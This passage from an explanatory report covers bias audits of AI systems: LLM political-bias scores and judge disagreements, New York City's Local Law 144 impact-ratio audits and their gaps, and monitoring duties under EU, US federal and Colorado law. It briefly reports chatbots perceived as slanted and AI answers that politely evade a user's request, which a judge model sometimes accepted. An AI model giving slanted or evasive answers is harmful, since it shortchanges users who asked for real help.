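| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 28% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | – |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% | 31% |

eWeek calls the top four a statistical tie. That is right for neighbouring scores, but with 1,350 independent pairs, chance would be unlikely to produce the three points between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5. The pairs are not fully independent, since about nine share each topic, so the margin of error is wider than the number of pairs suggests. At least the judge didn't put its own answers first.

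Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 re-graded a sample of 250 prompts, it disagreed with Claude most over Llama's score. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter reading seems better, because someone who asks for an essay and gets a polite evasion has been treated worse than someone who gets the essay. The two judges agreed closely in general, but that doesn't prove they were right, because models trained on similar text can miss the same problems.

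People can judge the answers instead. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors, in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning bias in how popular chatbots discussed contentious topics. Because both groups saw it, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 0.01%, which covers every kind of conversation, but it shows that the figure is a poor measure of bias in the conversations where political bias matters. A perceived slant may still be justified, since an accurate answer can favour one party's position.

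Anthropic is independent of the companies it tested but competes with all of them. An auditor with no such interest could run a similar test on the public version of ChatGPT, and could also test whether a user's name changes the responses. OpenAI has published the instructions it used to give the model a user's name, so that outside researchers can run their own experiments. These researchers could take requests from public collections of chats, have AI models from several companies judge the responses, and have people check a sample of the ratings. They could also run some tests of memory by creating new accounts with different histories.

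Such an audit could show that ChatGPT treats two names differently, but not how often this happens to real users. To measure the frequency, an auditor would need to know what people ask and how many share their names. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* recommends that companies disclose this kind of context.

OpenAI could also let outside auditors write the instructions for the judging model, then run them on private chats itself and return only the totals. Amsterdam officials did something similar when they ran the journalists' code on welfare records. The auditors could then choose the groups, the definition of harm and the cut-off score, but they would still have to trust OpenAI's choice of conversations.

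## New York City's annual bias audit and the laws on monitoring

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results.

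The law applies only if the tool's score, ranking or recommendation substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this narrowly, as relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. The law doesn't cover a recruiter who gives equal weight to the tool's score and a colleague's opinion.

### How the auditor calculates the impact ratio

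The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules illustrate it with a tool that chooses applicants to interview. Four of the seven racial and ethnic groups in that example are shown here.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
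| Hispanic | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race, which makes 23 ratios. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects one group half as often as another can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

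The ratio also doesn't account for chance. In the city's example, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths line, yet in a comparison planned in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.79, because the tool selected 7 of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The auditor could also have left this ratio out, because the rules allow auditors to exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

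Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the audit firm Holistic AI, objects that this misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 are men, women are interviewed at a third of the rate of men.

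### What the audit leaves out

The law requires comparisons only by sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor can ignore age and disability. It also doesn't require error rates. Suppose half of those 100 men and 100 women are qualified, and a tool selects 40 people of each sex. If 35 of the selected men are qualified but only 25 of the selected women are, the tool has rejected 30% of the qualified men and 50% of the qualified women, yet the impact ratio is still 1. Requiring error rates would be difficult, though, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done the job.

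The employer's summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and each group's numbers, rates and ratios. The employer must also publish the date it began using the tool. Nobody has to repeat the audit when the vendor updates the software, so a tool that becomes biased a month after its audit can run for another 11 months before anyone has to check it.

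Even a yearly audit may contain no new data. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of those appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 versions.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the automated hiring tool from 13, with only 11 posting both. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

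An employer with no visible audit hasn't necessarily broken the law. It might not use an automated hiring tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might have posted the audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

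Leaving that decision to employers also weakens the audits that are published. Two companies can use the same tool slightly differently, and only one has to publish an audit. A company that expects a bad result has a reason to give the tool's score slightly less weight, or to not publish the audit. The maximum fine for a year of violations is $547,500, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

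Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results publish their audits, but only a tenth of those with bad results do, the public sees 25 good audits and five bad ones. About 17% of the published audits show a low ratio, although 50% of the tools have one. If more employers with bad results then stop publishing, hiring software will appear to be getting fairer even if no applicant is treated differently.

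### What the published audits contain

Much of the difference between the two studies' disparity rates comes from the unit they counted. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found that nine of 386 (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits, and 53% of their 116 had at least one ratio that low. If 2.3% of ratios were low and each audit had 23 independent ratios, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

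Each audit covers so many small groups that some low ratios will occur by chance. If a fair tool selects 45% of everyone, a group of 50 people will still have a selection rate below 36% (four-fifths of 45%) about 8% of the time. The 53% therefore does not mean that half of the tools are biased.

Missing data could hide larger gaps. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants greatly outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change each result. In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 ÷ 640, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

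Under worst-case assumptions about applicants whose group is unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in audits that disclosed how many such applicants there were. The figure falls to 28% under the more realistic assumption that these applicants have the same mix of groups as the rest.

The rules allow audits to use test data when an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, whatever the real tool does, so such an audit can't measure the tool's bias.

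### The state's check on the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the department's first two years of enforcement had been ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department.

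Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review could therefore find flaws in published audits but could not detect failure to publish an audit, which is probably the more common violation.

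The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is a weak defence because most of the test complaints were misdirected. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

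WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note from November, tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, but neither development changes what an auditor has to calculate.

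### Duties to keep monitoring

Other governments have written, and in one case withdrawn, duties that are broader than New York's yearly calculation.

| Law or policy | Who must check | What they check | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies, through an auditor | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Every year | Anyone who finds the summary online |
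| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers, who develop the system | Whether it still meets the Act's requirements | Throughout its life, with no fixed interval | The provider, and regulators on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, who use the system | How it operates, following the provider's instructions | During use, with no fixed interval | The provider where relevant, and regulators if there is a risk |
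| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Harmful effects, including possible civil rights violations | Periodically, on the agency's own schedule | The agency, and the White House budget office on request |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No general duty to monitor for bias | – | – | – |

The EU AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider and the regulator. Neither article specifies a fairness measure.

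These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that amendments to the Act came into force six days before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that the Act treats as high-risk because it is part of a product under EU safety law. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether this monitoring finds bias.

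The amendments also address the shortage of data on which groups people belong to, through a new Article 4a that allows organisations to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems, while the new one also covers deployers and other kinds of AI. The use must be "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). DLA Piper adds that a provider of a high-risk system must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. An employer could use the permission to compare error rates by ethnicity, but Article 4a doesn't require anyone to do so.

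American federal agencies already have monitoring duties. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it and assess its impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it. They must then monitor it, "where feasible", for harmful effects. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it. Intelligence agencies are exempt. The Australian standard, by contrast, binds only agencies that adopt it.

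The memorandum has two large gaps. First, it exempts pilots of limited scale and duration if the agency's chief AI officer approves them, though agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable. A pilot like Amsterdam's, in which flags led to real investigations, could qualify. Second, agencies don't have to publish the error rates or disparities they find, though they must publish summaries of any waivers and of any decisions that a use presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact.

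Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others had reclassified certain uses of AI, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. A reclassification can be correct, but it can also let agencies avoid the requirements, as employers can in New York, because in both cases the organisation itself decides whether the rules apply to it.

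Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone furthest, requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. The state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both duties but keeps requirements to disclose the use of automated tools and retain records. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

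### Finding bias or producing paperwork

Critics of mandatory audits can point to the audit with random scores and to employers that decided the law didn't cover them. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York's audits and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Some auditors agree that the required calculation is too narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds checks on how the company governs the tool and assesses its risks. These checks could make an audit more informative, but a company can produce the documents for them without measuring any gap between groups.

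Critics of Colorado's 2024 AI law objected mainly to its burden. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to concerns about overregulation. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The old law never took effect, so nobody knows whether its yearly assessments would have found bias.

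New York's audits do find disparities, and without the law the public would probably have seen few of them. Some employers also act as if the results matter. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere. Another removed an audit with ratios below 0.8 from its website. These actions suggest that companies avoid bad publicity, but neither study shows that an employer made a tool fairer because of an audit. Meta's housing settlement is better evidence that a legal duty can narrow a disparity, but the settlement set numerical targets, and none of these laws do.

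New York specifies a measure of bias but not a response to a bad result. The EU and the federal memorandum can require an organisation to stop using a system, but they don't specify which measure to use or how large a gap should trigger this. Because of these omissions, an organisation can comply with either approach without correcting a bias.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish the audits in one place and keep the old versions. Employers then couldn't quietly replace or remove a bad result. They could still decide that the law doesn't cover their tool. To prevent that, the city would also need to apply the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score.

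Two other states rely less on audits. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Connecticut will require notices to applicants from October 2027 instead of bias audits, but its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues. This gives employers a reason to test without making them publish the results. But the incentive depends on lawsuits, and few rejected applicants will have the evidence to bring one.
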